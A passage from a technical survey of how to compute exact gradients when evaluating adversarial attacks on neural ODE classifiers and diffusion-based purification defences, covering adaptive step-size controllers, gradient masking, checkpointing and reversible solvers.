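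Implicit steps don't generally make the state recoverable either. At $hk = -10$, backward Euler multiplies the state by $1/11$ on each forward step and by $-1/9$ on each step back. After ten steps forward and ten back, about $10^{-20}$ of the starting value remains. The recovered states stay finite, so the attacker gets no warning that they are wrong. Gholami and colleagues remark that switching to an implicit scheme doesn't help. That holds for backward Euler but not for every implicit scheme. The trapezoid rule's step factor satisfies $R(x)R(-x) = 1$, so the rule retraces linear decay exactly if it takes the same steps and solves each one precisely. The exception is $hk = -2$, where the forward factor is zero.

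More recent work tries to get the stability of implicit solvers with less computation. Zhang and colleagues split the dynamics into parts so that each step needs only linear solves. *Training Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with Explicit Exponential Integration Methods* (2024) explores explicit steps that treat the linear part of the decay with an exact exponential. *Structure-Preserving Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Stiff Systems* (2025) learns a linear part whose eigenvalues must all have negative real parts, so decay is built into the model. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Model Order Reduction of Stiff Systems* (Caldana and Hesthaven, 2025) rescales time so that an explicit solver can take a reasonable number of steps.

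These methods reduce the computation needed for the forward solve, but they do not make reversing it reliable. If rescaling time leaves the map from $z(0)$ to $z(T)$ unchanged, a backward solve still amplifies errors in $z(T)$ by the same factor. An explicit solver can therefore handle a model's forward solve easily even when a backward solve cannot reconstruct the trajectory from $z(T)$.

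## Adaptive step sizes and what to differentiate

An adaptive solver computes its step sizes from the state, so a small change to the image changes both the step sizes and the states. The attacker has to decide whether the gradient should include both effects.

### How the image determines the steps

Let $u$ and $v$ be the fifth-order and fourth-order answers that Dopri5 computes in a trial step from $z_n$. For a state with $d$ components, Huang and colleagues give the usual formula for comparing their difference with the tolerance:

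$$\text{err} = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{u_i - v_i}{\text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot\max(|z_{n,i}|,|u_i|)}\right)^{2}} .$$

Here atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances, which Huang and colleagues set to the same value. The controller accepts the step if err is at most 1. Either way, the next trial has size

$$h_{\text{new}} = h\cdot\min\!\Big(10,\ \max\!\big(0.2,\ 0.9\,(1/\text{err})^{1/(q+1)}\big)\Big),$$

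where $q$ is the lower of the two orders, so 4 for Dopri5. The error of one step grows roughly as $h^{q+1}$, so multiplying $h$ by $(1/\text{err})^{1/(q+1)}$ would bring err to exactly 1. The safety factor of 0.9 makes another rejection less likely, and the limits of 0.2 and 10 keep the step from changing too abruptly.

torchdiffeq averages the error over the whole batch and uses one step size for all of it, so an image's logits depend slightly on the other images in its batch. torchode avoids this coupling by solving each equation independently. When the solver shares a step size, an evaluator should confirm that attacks succeed in the batches the deployed model would process.

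### What the steps contribute to the gradient

Let $\Phi(z_0; t_1,\dots,t_{N-1})$ be the final state when the solver starts at $z_0$ and its accepted steps end at times $t_1,\dots,t_{N-1}$ and finally at $T$. An adaptive solver makes these times depend on $z_0$, so the derivative of the deployed model has two parts:

$$\frac{dz_N}{dz_0} = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial z_0} + \sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial t_n}\,\frac{d t_n}{d z_0}.$$

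Treating the accepted steps as constants gives only the first part. The exact solution does not depend on the grid, so $\partial\Phi/\partial t_n$ measures only how the solver's error changes when a grid point moves. The second part is therefore usually small at a tight tolerance but may matter at a loose one.

A small example shows both parts. The equation is $dz/dt = -z$ with $z_0 = 1$ and $T = 0.5$. Euler's method advances the state, and Heun's method serves only to estimate the error. Their results differ by $h^2z/2$. With an absolute tolerance of 0.045, no relative tolerance and, for now, no safety factor, err equals $h^2z/0.09$. A first trial step of 0.4 gives an err of 1.78, so the controller rejects it and tries 0.3, which passes. The solver then shortens the last step to 0.2 to end at $T$, and the final state is $0.7\times0.8 = 0.56$.

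A larger $z_0$ would have increased the error of the rejected trial and shortened the accepted step that followed, which is $0.3/\sqrt{z_0}$. The derivative with respect to $z_0$ depends on how much of this effect the attacker includes when differentiating.

| What the attacker differentiates | Derivative |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the rejected trial | 0.575 |
| Accepted steps only, with their sizes constant | 0.560 |
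| The first step size, but not the last | 0.680 |
| The exact solution | 0.607 |

Starting at 1.001 raises the final state by 0.000575, so the first row is the derivative of the deployed model. The second row is 3% too small. The third row comes from a programming error. When the first step becomes shorter, the last has to become longer, but the code treats the last step as constant, so the end time appears to move. This adds a term proportional to $f(z_N,T)$, which does not vanish at tight tolerances. As the tolerance in the example shrinks, the first two rows approach 0.607, but a derivative that includes every step size except the last approaches 0.779.

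Numerical analysts knew of this problem long before neural ODEs. Eberhard and Bischof (1999), in *Automatic Differentiation of Numerical Integration Algorithms*, noted the special role of the final time step when software differentiates an adaptive solver. Alexe and Sandu (2009), in *On the Discrete Adjoints of Adaptive Time Stepping Algorithms*, found that reverse-mode differentiation produces spurious derivatives of the step sizes, which can make the gradient inconsistent with the adjoint equation. They restored consistency by cancelling these derivatives. This suits someone who wants the gradient of the ideal model, but an attacker wants the gradient of the deployed model, which includes the effect of the step sizes, provided that the code tracks all of them correctly.

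### Differentiating the step search

Backpropagating through the whole run, including rejected trials, gives the deployed model's exact derivative wherever that derivative exists, but it takes the most memory. Zhuang and colleagues argue against this naive method in their ACA paper. If the solver needs $m$ trials on average for each accepted step, the graph is $m$ times as deep as the graph of the accepted steps alone. Each trial passes only its step size to the next, with nothing like a residual connection to preserve the gradient, so they warn that the gradient might vanish or explode.

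The controller's formula partly supports this warning. When err is exactly proportional to $h^{q+1}$, the new step size does not depend on the old one. In the example, a first trial of 0.45 would also have led to 0.3. The derivative along the chain of step sizes is then correctly zero. But when the upper limit applies, the new step is ten times the old one, so $k$ such steps in a row multiply the derivative by $10^k$. With Dopri5 the limit applies whenever err is below about $6\times10^{-6}$, which can happen when the first trial is far too short. Kidger has seen backpropagation through the controller cause faulty gradients that hindered training, but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

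The step-size search is redundant for recomputing the accepted states, and Zhuang and colleagues call it redundant, but the rejected trial in the example does affect the derivative of the deployed model, as Kidger also notes. ACA treats the accepted step sizes as constants and ignores this effect. The resulting gradient error is small at a tight tolerance, and the computation graph is shallower, so ACA is a sensible default for an attack. At a loose tolerance, the attacker can compute the gradient with and without this effect on a few images and compare the signs.

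### Jumps and frozen grids

No gradient can show what happens when the controller's decision changes. With the safety factor of 0.9 back in the example, the controller accepts the first trial step of 0.4 if $z_0$ is at most 0.5625, but for a slightly larger $z_0$ it rejects the trial and takes a step of 0.36. The final state jumps from 0.3038 to 0.3096 at this threshold. An attacker who wants to raise the final state gains as much from crossing the threshold as from increasing $z_0$ by about 0.01 on either side. Both values are more than 0.03 below the exact value of 0.341, so the jump is smaller than the solver's error. At a tight tolerance, such jumps also become small.

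The output doesn't always jump when the number of accepted steps changes. If a shrinking step begins to end just short of $T$, the solver adds a very short last step, and the output changes continuously, although its slope may not. This appears to have happened when Huang and colleagues attacked an ordinary neural ODE that used Dopri5 with a tolerance of 0.001. The steps ended at 0.097, 0.423 and 1 after one iteration of PGD, and at 0.094, 0.409, 0.981 and 1 after 1,000 iterations.

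To avoid jumps during the attack, the attacker can freeze the grid:

1. Run the deployed model on the current image and record the accepted step sizes.
2. Build a solver that takes exactly these steps, with no error estimate and no rejections.
3. Run several iterations of PGD on this fixed map.
4. Test the altered image on the deployed model, record its new grid and repeat.

At the image that supplied the grid, this gives the same gradient as treating the accepted steps as constants. As the attack changes the image, the gradient becomes a surrogate, because the deployed solver would choose different steps. But the function stays fixed, so the attacker can compare loss values across iterations. Attacks such as those in AutoAttack need this because they halve their step size when the loss stops rising.

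### Adaptive steps in the backward solve

The adjoint method uses a new grid for the backward solve, so the accuracy of its gradient depends on the backward tolerance. In the linear example, solving the adjoint equation with Euler's method gives 0.5 with one step and approaches 0.607 as the number of steps grows, regardless of the two steps the deployed model took.

The backward controller's step sizes also depend on which errors its estimate includes. The standard training setup includes errors in the weight gradient, which an attack can omit. Kidger reports that, even in training, leaving them out reduced the computation in the backward pass by 40% to 62% for two kinds of model and by 5% for continuous normalising flows.

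A large absolute tolerance can leave the error in $a$ unchecked. If atol is $10^{-3}$ and the entries of $a$ are around $10^{-6}$, an error a thousand times larger than $a$ can pass the test, so the state alone determines the steps. Cross-entropy on a confident classifier produces gradients this small. Scaling up the loss makes the controller respond to $a$ and take shorter steps, so it can change the gradient's direction, which it would not do on a fixed grid. A margin loss can have the same effect because it keeps $a$ from starting out so small.

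### What the libraries do

The torchdiffeq README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, recommends the adjoint method over backpropagation through `odeint`. Kidger, who wrote Diffrax and helped develop torchdiffeq, said in 2021 that neither library backpropagates through step-size selection. According to a comment in the source code of lyapax, a JAX library built on Diffrax, Diffrax's adaptive controller blocks the gradient through both the step-size adjustment and the guess for the first step.

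The PyTorch library torchdyn turns off gradients in the function that adapts the step size, but not in the function that picks the first step from the input. torchode uses adaptive steps by default, but its documentation does not specify whether backpropagation through the solver includes the controller. An attacker can find out by solving again on the recorded grid and comparing the gradients. If they differ by more than rounding error, the library differentiates at least part of the step selection.

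Kidger's statement may not apply to papers that used early releases of torchdiffeq. A file on Hugging Face that resembles early torchdiffeq code computes the new step size in a function with no visible instruction to block gradients.

### Huang and colleagues' stabilised block

The best-known claim that adaptive steps mask gradients comes from Huang and colleagues. Their ODE block links two states, $x$ and $z$, through one weight matrix $W$:

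$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a strictly increasing activation and $\gamma$ a damping factor. They prove that the block is stable when $\gamma$ is small and positive, but by default their experiments use $\gamma = 0$. In the version they call SOBlock, the ODE block replaces only the first layer of a conventional residual network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and attacked it within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

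Their comparison of solvers used a large residual network, WRN-34-10, as the base. The values are accuracies in per cent.

| Solver | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, one step | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
| RK4, one step | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.01 | 93.98 | 64.66 | 46.40 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |

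Two other adaptive solvers also gave high robust accuracy. An ordinary neural ODE followed the same pattern. Its robust accuracy was 0% with both fixed-step solvers and 42.69% under 20-step PGD with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1.

Huang and colleagues then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and SPSA on smaller models based on a ten-layer residual network with 64 channels. SONet is a version made entirely of their ODE blocks. The last row gives results for a conventional network they trained on adversarial examples with the TRADES method.

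| Model | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| TRADES network | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

These results show that PGD overstated the robustness of the smaller SOBlock. SPSA was the weaker attack on the TRADES network, yet it succeeded on about 50 percentage points more of SOBlock's images than PGD did. The 71.20% figure is for the larger model, for which the paper reports neither attack. It is probably inflated too, but the tables don't show by how much.

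The cause is much less certain. In their 2021 slides, Huang and colleagues blame the adaptive steps, which they say confound the gradients by changing from one PGD iteration to the next. But changing the steps does not in itself make a gradient wrong, because each iteration can use the gradient for its current steps. The steps also changed little. At a tolerance of 0.1, Dopri5 took two steps on the ordinary neural ODE, and the point between them moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 iterations.

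The effect of tolerance is also evidence against this explanation. If the attack failed because its gradient left out the derivatives of the step sizes, a tolerance 100 times tighter should have removed most of the apparent robustness. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy fell only from 71.20% to 63.87% with Dopri5 and from 66.00% to 65.03% with Bosh3, a third-order adaptive solver. These results do not rule out every controller effect, because an incorrectly tracked end time or an exploding chain of step sizes could persist at a tighter tolerance.

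The fixed-step rows cannot resolve this question because each row is a separately trained network, and changing the solver also changed the weights and the number of steps. A cleaner test would keep the adaptive model's weights, freeze its time grid and run PGD again.

Loss saturation explains much of the second table. PGD used cross-entropy, while the Carlini–Wagner attack and SPSA used margins between logits. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also needs gradients, reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0% with the adaptive solver in place, so with a margin loss the gradients led to an adversarial example for every image. PGD started from the unaltered image, and if cross-entropy's gradient rounds to zero there, PGD never changes the image, however many iterations it runs. This fits the small drop in accuracy from 62.35% to 55.43% between 20 and 1,000 steps. Saturation doesn't by itself explain why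 PGD succeeded against the networks with fixed steps, unless those networks were less confident.

Adjoint error remains possible because the paper does not specify which gradient the attacks used. The README for Huang and colleagues' code lists torchdiffeq 0.0.1 and gives the attack commands, but not whether the models call `odeint` or `odeint_adjoint`. That early version may have differentiated the step-size controller if the models called `odeint`. If they called `odeint_adjoint`, the attack would have depended on a backward solve, possibly at a tolerance as loose as 0.1.

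A severe adjoint error is less likely for two reasons. With $\gamma = 0$, the eigenvalues of the block's Jacobian are purely imaginary, so the block has no strong decay at any one moment for a backward solve to amplify. And if the fixed-step attacks also used the adjoint method, they reached 0% despite its inconsistency over a single step of size 1. But the success of the Carlini–Wagner attack does not rule out adjoint error, because a margin loss enlarges $a$, which also tightens the error control in an adaptive backward solve.

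One could separate these explanations by running PGD on the same trained SOBlock with both losses, trying each with the original gradient and with one from a frozen grid. If switching to the margin loss alone broke the model, saturation would be the main cause, as long as the original gradient did not come from an adaptive adjoint solve. If switching to the frozen grid alone broke it, the cause would be the controller or the adjoint method.

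### The time horizon as a rival explanation

In *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) reject the gradient-masking account and attribute the robustness of neural ODEs to the time horizon, the length of the interval from 0 to $T$. The paper is mainly about knowledge distillation, in which a neural ODE learns from a trained residual network's output probabilities as well as the true labels. They tested models with and without distillation on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

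They start with a model with $T = 1$ and no distillation. It was less robust than a residual network, even though the usual neural ODE, as they describe it, uses the adaptive solver Dopri5. They conclude that masked gradients cannot be the source of robustness. With distillation and $T = 100$, the CIFAR-10 model resisted attacks up to a budget of 20/255, compared with 8/255 for $T = 1$. They also trained a model with $T = 500$ and no distillation, which correctly classified 69.94% of clean images, 25.07% of images under PGD with a budget of 8/255, and 20.24% at 20/255.

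The result for $T = 1$ counts against any claim that adaptive steps always defeat PGD, but it does not show that the gradients of the long-horizon models were sound. Chu and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, PGD and MI-FGSM (iterative FGSM with momentum). By their formula, PGD took 10 steps at a budget of 8/255 and 24 at 20/255. They ran neither a gradient-free attack nor the Carlini–Wagner attack, the two attacks that exposed SOBlock.

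Their own results give some reason to suspect masking. Increasing the budget from 8/255 to 20/255 lowered the accuracy of the $T = 500$ model by less than five percentage points, and Athalye and colleagues list little gain from a larger budget as a symptom of masking. A long horizon also makes vanishing gradients and backward-solve errors more likely, and SODEF too showed a symptom of masking when Kang and colleagues increased $T$.

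Chu and colleagues show that robust accuracy under PGD rises with the time horizon $T$. A longer horizon may make a model more robust, mask its gradients by making it harder to differentiate, or both. The rise is therefore weak evidence of real robustness until someone attacks the same models with SPSA or Square Attack.

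## Fitting an exact gradient into memory

Backpropagation through a long solve can need more memory than a GPU has. In those cases, researchers have often switched to the adjoint method or a less demanding approximation. An attacker rarely needs to switch, because several schemes compute the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation with far less memory and moderate extra computation.

### What the full graph takes

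Suppose the state of an ODE block has 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, stored as 32-bit floats, and the attacker processes 128 images at once. One copy of the state takes

$$64 \times 32 \times 32 \times 4 \times 128 \text{ bytes} = 32 \text{ MiB}.$$

If the solver takes 100 accepted Dopri5 steps with six evaluations of $f$ each, and backpropagation stores ten activations of this size per evaluation, the full graph holds 6,000 arrays. These take 187.5 GiB, more memory than most single GPUs have. Rejected trial steps add to this if the library records them.

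Attacks on diffusion-based purification have the same problem. This defence adds random noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to denoise images, before passing the result to a classifier. The denoising numerically solves a stochastic differential equation, a differential equation with a random term. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking five denoising steps of a 2 GB model on 256 × 256 images takes up to 25 GB of memory. At that rate, fifty steps would take well over 200 GB.

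### Smaller batches

A smaller batch is the first thing to try, because it keeps the gradient exact and requires no new code. In the example, cutting the batch from eight images to one reduces the memory for the full graph from 11.7 GiB to 1.5 GiB, but a small batch leaves much of a GPU idle.

When a solver uses one step size for the whole batch, as in torchdiffeq, it takes different steps on a smaller batch. If the deployed model processes images in large batches, the attacker can record the solver's steps on a full batch and reuse them for each smaller batch.

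### Storing states instead of graphs

If the full graph is still too large, or single images are too slow, the attacker can store only the accepted states and rebuild the graph one step at a time. This is how ACA works:

1. Run the solver forward with gradient tracking switched off, and keep each accepted state $z_n$ and its time $t_n$.
2. Starting with the last step, load $z_n$ and repeat that single step at its recorded size, this time with gradient tracking on.
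3. Backpropagate $a_{n+1}$ through this small graph to get $a_n$, delete the graph and go on to the previous step.

In the example, the 100 states take 3.1 GiB and the graph of one step takes 1.9 GiB, so the peak is 5.0 GiB. The extra computation is one more forward run of each accepted step. Kidger estimates that a forward and a backward pass together take at most about as much computation as four forward passes, so the extra run raises that limit to about five.

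The gradient is exact for the accepted steps with their sizes held constant. The main text of the ACA paper describes the third step as a discretisation of the adjoint equation, but the pseudo-code in the appendix multiplies by the derivative of the solver's step. An attacker should follow the appendix, because an off-the-shelf discretisation of the adjoint equation would bring back the inconsistency between the two gradients.

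*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) uses the same scheme against diffusion-based purification. It describes the scheme's memory use as constant, leaving out the stored states. That is reasonable for a diffusion model because each state is an image, and a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images takes only 1.5 MiB, much less than the activations inside the denoising network. In the ODE block above, however, the stored states take more memory than the graph of one step.

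The attacker can shrink the graph further. In the backward formulas for a Runge–Kutta step, each product $J_i^\top \bar k_i$ involves only one evaluation of $f$, so the attacker can recompute the inputs $y_1, \dots, y_6$ without a graph, then build and discard the graph of one evaluation at a time. *Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* uses this procedure, with the partner coefficients from Sanz-Serna's analysis. Despite its name, the method works with ordinary explicit solvers and doesn't reconstruct states backwards. It lowers peak memory in the example to 3.6 GiB but requires running each step forward a third time.

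### Storing fewer states

Gholami and colleagues designed ANODE for networks with several ODE blocks. The forward pass stores only the input of each block. The backward pass re-solves one block at a time from its stored input, keeps the block's whole graph, backpropagates through it and frees the memory for the next block. If the example's 100 steps were spread evenly over four blocks, peak memory would fall from 187.5 GiB to about 47 GiB. For a classifier with a single ODE block, ANODE in this basic form saves no memory, because the backward pass needs that block's full graph.

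To save memory inside a block, the attacker can store evenly spaced states, say every tenth one. Before the backward pass enters a segment of ten steps, the solver runs the segment again from its first state. Keeping the graph of all ten steps takes about 19 GiB, while keeping only the segment's states and rebuilding the graph one step at a time, as ACA does, takes 2.5 GiB. Gholami and colleagues note that machine learning researchers rediscovered the idea of storing only some states for recurrent networks, where they stored about √N states for N steps.

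Even spacing is not the best use of the memory. Once the backward pass has finished with the last segment, the memory that held its first state is free, and the attacker can use it for a new checkpoint in an earlier segment. Griewank and Walther worked out the optimal placement, known as binomial checkpointing. With room for $c$ states, and with each step run forward at most $r$ times before the run that builds its graph, the scheme can handle up to

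$$\binom{c+r}{c}$$

steps. With $c = 13$ and $r = 2$ that is 105 steps, enough for the example. With $c = r = 10$ it is 184,756, so very long solves need only a few more checkpoints and repetitions. The placement depends on the total number of steps, which an adaptive solver reveals only at the end. The attacker then needs one extra forward solve to count them, unless the attack already uses a frozen grid.

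The table compares the options for the example. Memory for the weights is extra.

| What the attacker keeps | Peak memory | Forward runs of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 187.5 GiB | 100 |
| Full graph, one image at a time | 1.5 GiB | 100 for each image |
| Every accepted state | 5.0 GiB | 200 |
| Every accepted state, graph of one evaluation | 3.6 GiB | 300 |
| Every tenth state, then the states of one segment | 2.5 GiB | 290 |
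| 13 states in binomial placement | 2.3 GiB | 285 |
| Starting state only | 1.9 GiB | 5,050 |

Every row gives the same gradient, up to rounding, when the recorded steps are the same. In the last three rows, the graph of a single step takes up most of the memory, so storing fewer states would save little. Building the graph one evaluation at a time would reduce that memory, and combining this with binomial placement brings the peak below 1 GiB.

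Checkpointing saves memory but does not change which function the attacker differentiates. Zhuang and colleagues point out that their naive method would still backpropagate through the search for step sizes if checkpointing were applied to it. An attacker who wants the derivative of the step sizes can therefore still use checkpoints, but the recomputation must also repeat the rejected trials.

### Reversible solvers

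MALI, whose backward pass undoes the forward steps, is one of several reversible solvers. Kidger ranks reversible solvers second for training, after direct backpropagation. But an attacker can't choose the solver, and a reversible solver gives an exact gradient only if the model is deployed with it. If the model is deployed with Dopri5, substituting a reversible solver gives the exact gradient of a different function, which is a surrogate gradient for the deployed model.

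MALI uses the asynchronous leapfrog method, which carries a second variable $v$, an estimate of the slope, along with the state $z$. One step is

$$m = z + \tfrac h2 v, \qquad u = f\!\left(m,\, t+\tfrac h2\right), \qquad v' = 2u - v, \qquad z' = m + \tfrac h2 v' .$$

To undo a step, the solver computes the same midpoint from the other end, $m = z' - \tfrac h2 v'$, evaluates $f$ there to get the same $u$, and recovers $v = 2u - v'$ and $z = m - \tfrac h2 v$. The ordinary midpoint method recomputes the slope from $z$ at every step and has no such formula. MALI's solver is second-order and needs one evaluation of $f$ per step. MALI keeps only the final pair $(z_N, v_N)$ and the accepted times. When Zhuang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with four GPUs, MALI fitted into memory, but ACA and the naive method did not.

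An attacker who implements MALI has to track gradients for both $z$ and $v$, although the published pseudo-code mentions a gradient only for $z$. The solver starts from $v_0 = f(z_0, t_0)$, so the input also affects the result through $v_0$. For one step of 0.75 on $f(z) = -z^2$ from $z_0 = 1$, the derivative of the final state with respect to $z_0$ is 0.766, but leaving out the path through $v_0$ gives 0.063.

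The method is also unstable when the solution decays. On $dz/dt = kz$ with $x = hk$, each step multiplies one combination of $z$ and $v$ by $x + \sqrt{x^2+1}$, which approximates the exact factor. It multiplies another combination by $x - \sqrt{x^2+1}$, which is below −1 when $k$ is negative, so this combination starts tiny but grows. With $hk = -0.1$ and a starting value of 1, the solver gives −0.134 after 100 steps, while the exact value is 0.000045. A defence that relies on strong contraction is therefore unlikely to work as intended with this solver.

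Zhuang and colleagues offer a damped version that can be stable, $v' = v + 2\eta(u - v)$ with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. But damping makes the steps harder to undo, and at $\eta = 0.5$ they have no inverse. In the linear example, the two growth factors of a step now multiply to $1 - 2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.9$, running 100 steps backwards magnifies rounding errors in some combination of $z$ and $v$ by a factor of at least 70,000.

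The other general reversible solver in Kidger's thesis is reversible Heun. It carries a second copy $\hat z$ of the state and updates the two in turn:

$$\hat z_{n+1} = 2z_n - \hat z_n + h f(\hat z_n), \qquad z_{n+1} = z_n + \tfrac h2\big(f(\hat z_n) + f(\hat z_{n+1})\big).$$

It too is second-order, needs one new evaluation of $f$ per step and has poor stability. Kidger estimates that a gradient with a reversible solver takes about as much computation as six forward passes in total, because the backward pass has to undo each step and then run it forward again to build the graph. With asynchronous leapfrog, the attacker may be able to avoid one of the six by reusing the evaluation of $f$ made when undoing the step.

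McCallum and Foster (2024), in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, make a reversible solver out of any explicit one-step method. If $\Psi_h(z)$ is the change that the base method makes in a step of size $h$, their scheme is

$$y_{n+1} = \lambda y_n + (1-\lambda) z_n + \Psi_h(z_n), \qquad z_{n+1} = z_n - \Psi_{-h}(y_{n+1}),$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant slightly below 1. To undo a step, the solver first recovers $z_n$ from the second equation and then $y_n$ from the first. The scheme allows higher orders and has better stability than the two older solvers, but it takes two base steps per step. Recovering $y_n$ means dividing by $\lambda$, so rounding errors can grow on the way back. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a thousand steps can magnify them about 23,000 times.

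The gradient is therefore exact only up to rounding error, which can matter in long or strongly contracting solves. The attacker can measure this error by comparing the recovered starting state with the true one, which the feature extractor already provides. If they differ noticeably, checkpointing the same solver gives the exact gradient without undoing any steps.

### Surrogate gradients as a last resort

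A surrogate gradient comes from a process that resembles the deployed one but needs less computation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim use this approach to attack purification defences. The attacker backpropagates through a denoising process with fewer steps but tests the altered image on the full defence. In the memory example, storing the full graph for a surrogate with ten steps instead of 100 would take 19 GiB.

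The surrogate's gradient is not exact, no matter how short its backward pass is, and it can point in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with $f(z) = -z^2$, a one-step surrogate for the two-step Euler model would give −0.5 instead of 0.133. *ADBM* (2024) criticises the surrogate attack for not computing the full gradient. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) finds that the surrogate slightly degrades the gradient without any practical gain in performance.

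Memory alone is rarely a reason to use a surrogate, since checkpointing can reduce memory use to little more than the graph of one step requires. A surrogate makes more sense when computation is the limit, or when the solver's code cannot be differentiated and the attacker cannot rewrite it. A failed attack with a surrogate is weak evidence of robustness until the attacker has compared the surrogate with the exact gradient on at least a few images.

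### How checkpointing goes wrong

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recomputation repeats the forward pass exactly. The attacker can check this by comparing the end state of each recomputed step or segment with the next stored state. The two should be identical if the GPU operations are deterministic, and should differ only by rounding if they are not. This test catches most common faults.

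| Fault | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The step-size controller runs again during recomputation | The segment takes steps the deployed model did not take | Different step sizes or a different number of steps; end state misses the stored one |
| The code draws new noise or new dropout masks | The graph belongs to another random run | End state misses the stored one by a different amount each time |
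| Batch normalisation is in training mode | Each evaluation changes the layer's running averages, and images in a batch affect one another | Running averages change during the attack; logits of an unaltered image depend on the rest of its batch |
| One pass uses lower precision than the other | Later states and ReLU units can differ | Small mismatches that disappear when both passes use 32-bit floats |
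| The code stores states at output times only | The segment starts from a point between the solver's own steps | End state misses the stored one by roughly the solver's error |
| The code cuts the graph between segments | Part or all of the gradient is lost | States match, but the gradient is zero, missing or wrong |

Calling an adaptive solver separately on each segment introduces the first fault, because the solver estimates a new first step size each time and its later steps then differ too. Replaying the recorded step sizes avoids this. Storing states at output times causes a similar error, because many adaptive solvers step past the requested times and interpolate back to them. The interpolated states are accurate enough for a plot, but the deployed solver never continued from them.

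Switching the network to evaluation mode turns off dropout and makes batch normalisation use fixed averages, as it normally does in deployment. If the deployed model runs in training mode, the attacker has to save and restore the averages. Zhuang and colleagues' pseudo-code for ACA saves the network's internal state before each step and reloads it before every trial. In PyTorch, the saved state must be a full copy, because `state_dict` returns references to the live values, and reloading those changes nothing.

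Cut graphs are harder to spot. To save memory, an attacker's code must detach each stored state from the previous step's graph, then pass the gradient across the gap manually. Without this transfer, the input gradient is missing or zero, which is easy to notice, but a partial cut can go undetected. Dopri5 evaluates $f$ at the end of each accepted step and reuses this slope as the first slope of the next step. If the code loads the slope from storage as a constant, the recomputed states match exactly, but the gradient omits every path through that slope. Recomputing the slope from $z_n$ restores those paths.

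Kassis and colleagues looked for such faults in attacks on diffusion-based purification and report problems in all the earlier checkpointed implementations, including DiffAttack. Several of these probably relied on torchsde, a PyTorch library for stochastic differential equations. The library internally converts the time interval to a tensor, which rounds the times. Checkpointing code that doesn't account for this rounding calls the denoising network at slightly different times in the two passes. The mismatch per step is tiny, so a loose comparison of states could miss it.

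Kassis and colleagues also found code that did not reuse the random noise of the forward pass. In the basic defence, each step adds noise to the state, so the noise does not affect that step's derivative. New noise therefore does little harm if every step starts from its own stored state. It does more harm when the code recomputes segments of several steps, because noise in the first step changes the state at which the code differentiates the second. In guided purification, which steers the denoising by comparison with the original image, the guidance can also depend on the noise. Their tool, DiffGrad, therefore records and replays all the noise, and makes the GPU library choose deterministic operations.

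Guidance can also cut off part of the gradient. The original image enters the computation at every denoising step, so the loss depends on it through many paths that basic checkpointing leaves out. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which automatic differentiation software doesn't allow by default. Some recent defences start from pure noise and use the image only as guidance, so an attack that leaves out these paths has no useful gradient. A neural ODE has the same structure if its $f$ receives the image or features of the image as an extra input at every step.

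Kassis and colleagues found that the code labelled as checkpointing in another attack, DiffHammer, in effect computed Lee and Kim's surrogate gradient, and did so incorrectly. They obtained much stronger attacks after correcting the gradients. A paper's statement that its attack used "full gradients" therefore does not prove that it did.

An exact gradient is not enough against a random defence, because it is exact for only one draw of the noise. The attacker needs the average gradient over many draws, and *ADBM* faults an earlier checkpointed attack for using too few draws or too few iterations. Checkpointing saves enough memory for Kassis and colleagues to process up to 128 draws of a CIFAR-10 image in parallel. A neural ODE without randomness needs only one exact gradient per iteration.

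## How much the choice of gradient changes measured robustness

To measure how much a faulty gradient weakens an attack, an evaluator must attack the same trained model twice, changing only the gradient. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), which introduced the surrogate attack on purification defences, contains the most useful comparisons of this kind. The comparisons cover one neural ODE classifier, SODEF, and several defences that clean up an image before classifying it.

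### SODEF with two gradients

Kang and colleagues attached SODEF's stabilised ODE block to a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with TRADES. They froze the network's weights and replaced only its last layer. Under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the ODE block seemed to raise robust accuracy by about four percentage points. Lee and Kim report that the original code computes the attack gradient with the adjoint method, so they backpropagated through the solver instead.

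| Model | Gradient through the ODE block | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES network alone | none needed | 53.69% |
| With SODEF | adjoint method | 57.76% |
| With SODEF | backpropagation through the solver | 49.28% |

The better gradient reverses the ranking: the defended model is now less robust than the one without the defence.

The first two figures are identical to those Kang and colleagues published, so Lee and Kim probably ran only the third attack themselves. They don't say how many images they used for it. If they used 512, as in their diffusion experiments, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and the gap to the undefended network is only twice that. With all 10,000 test images, the standard error would be half a point.

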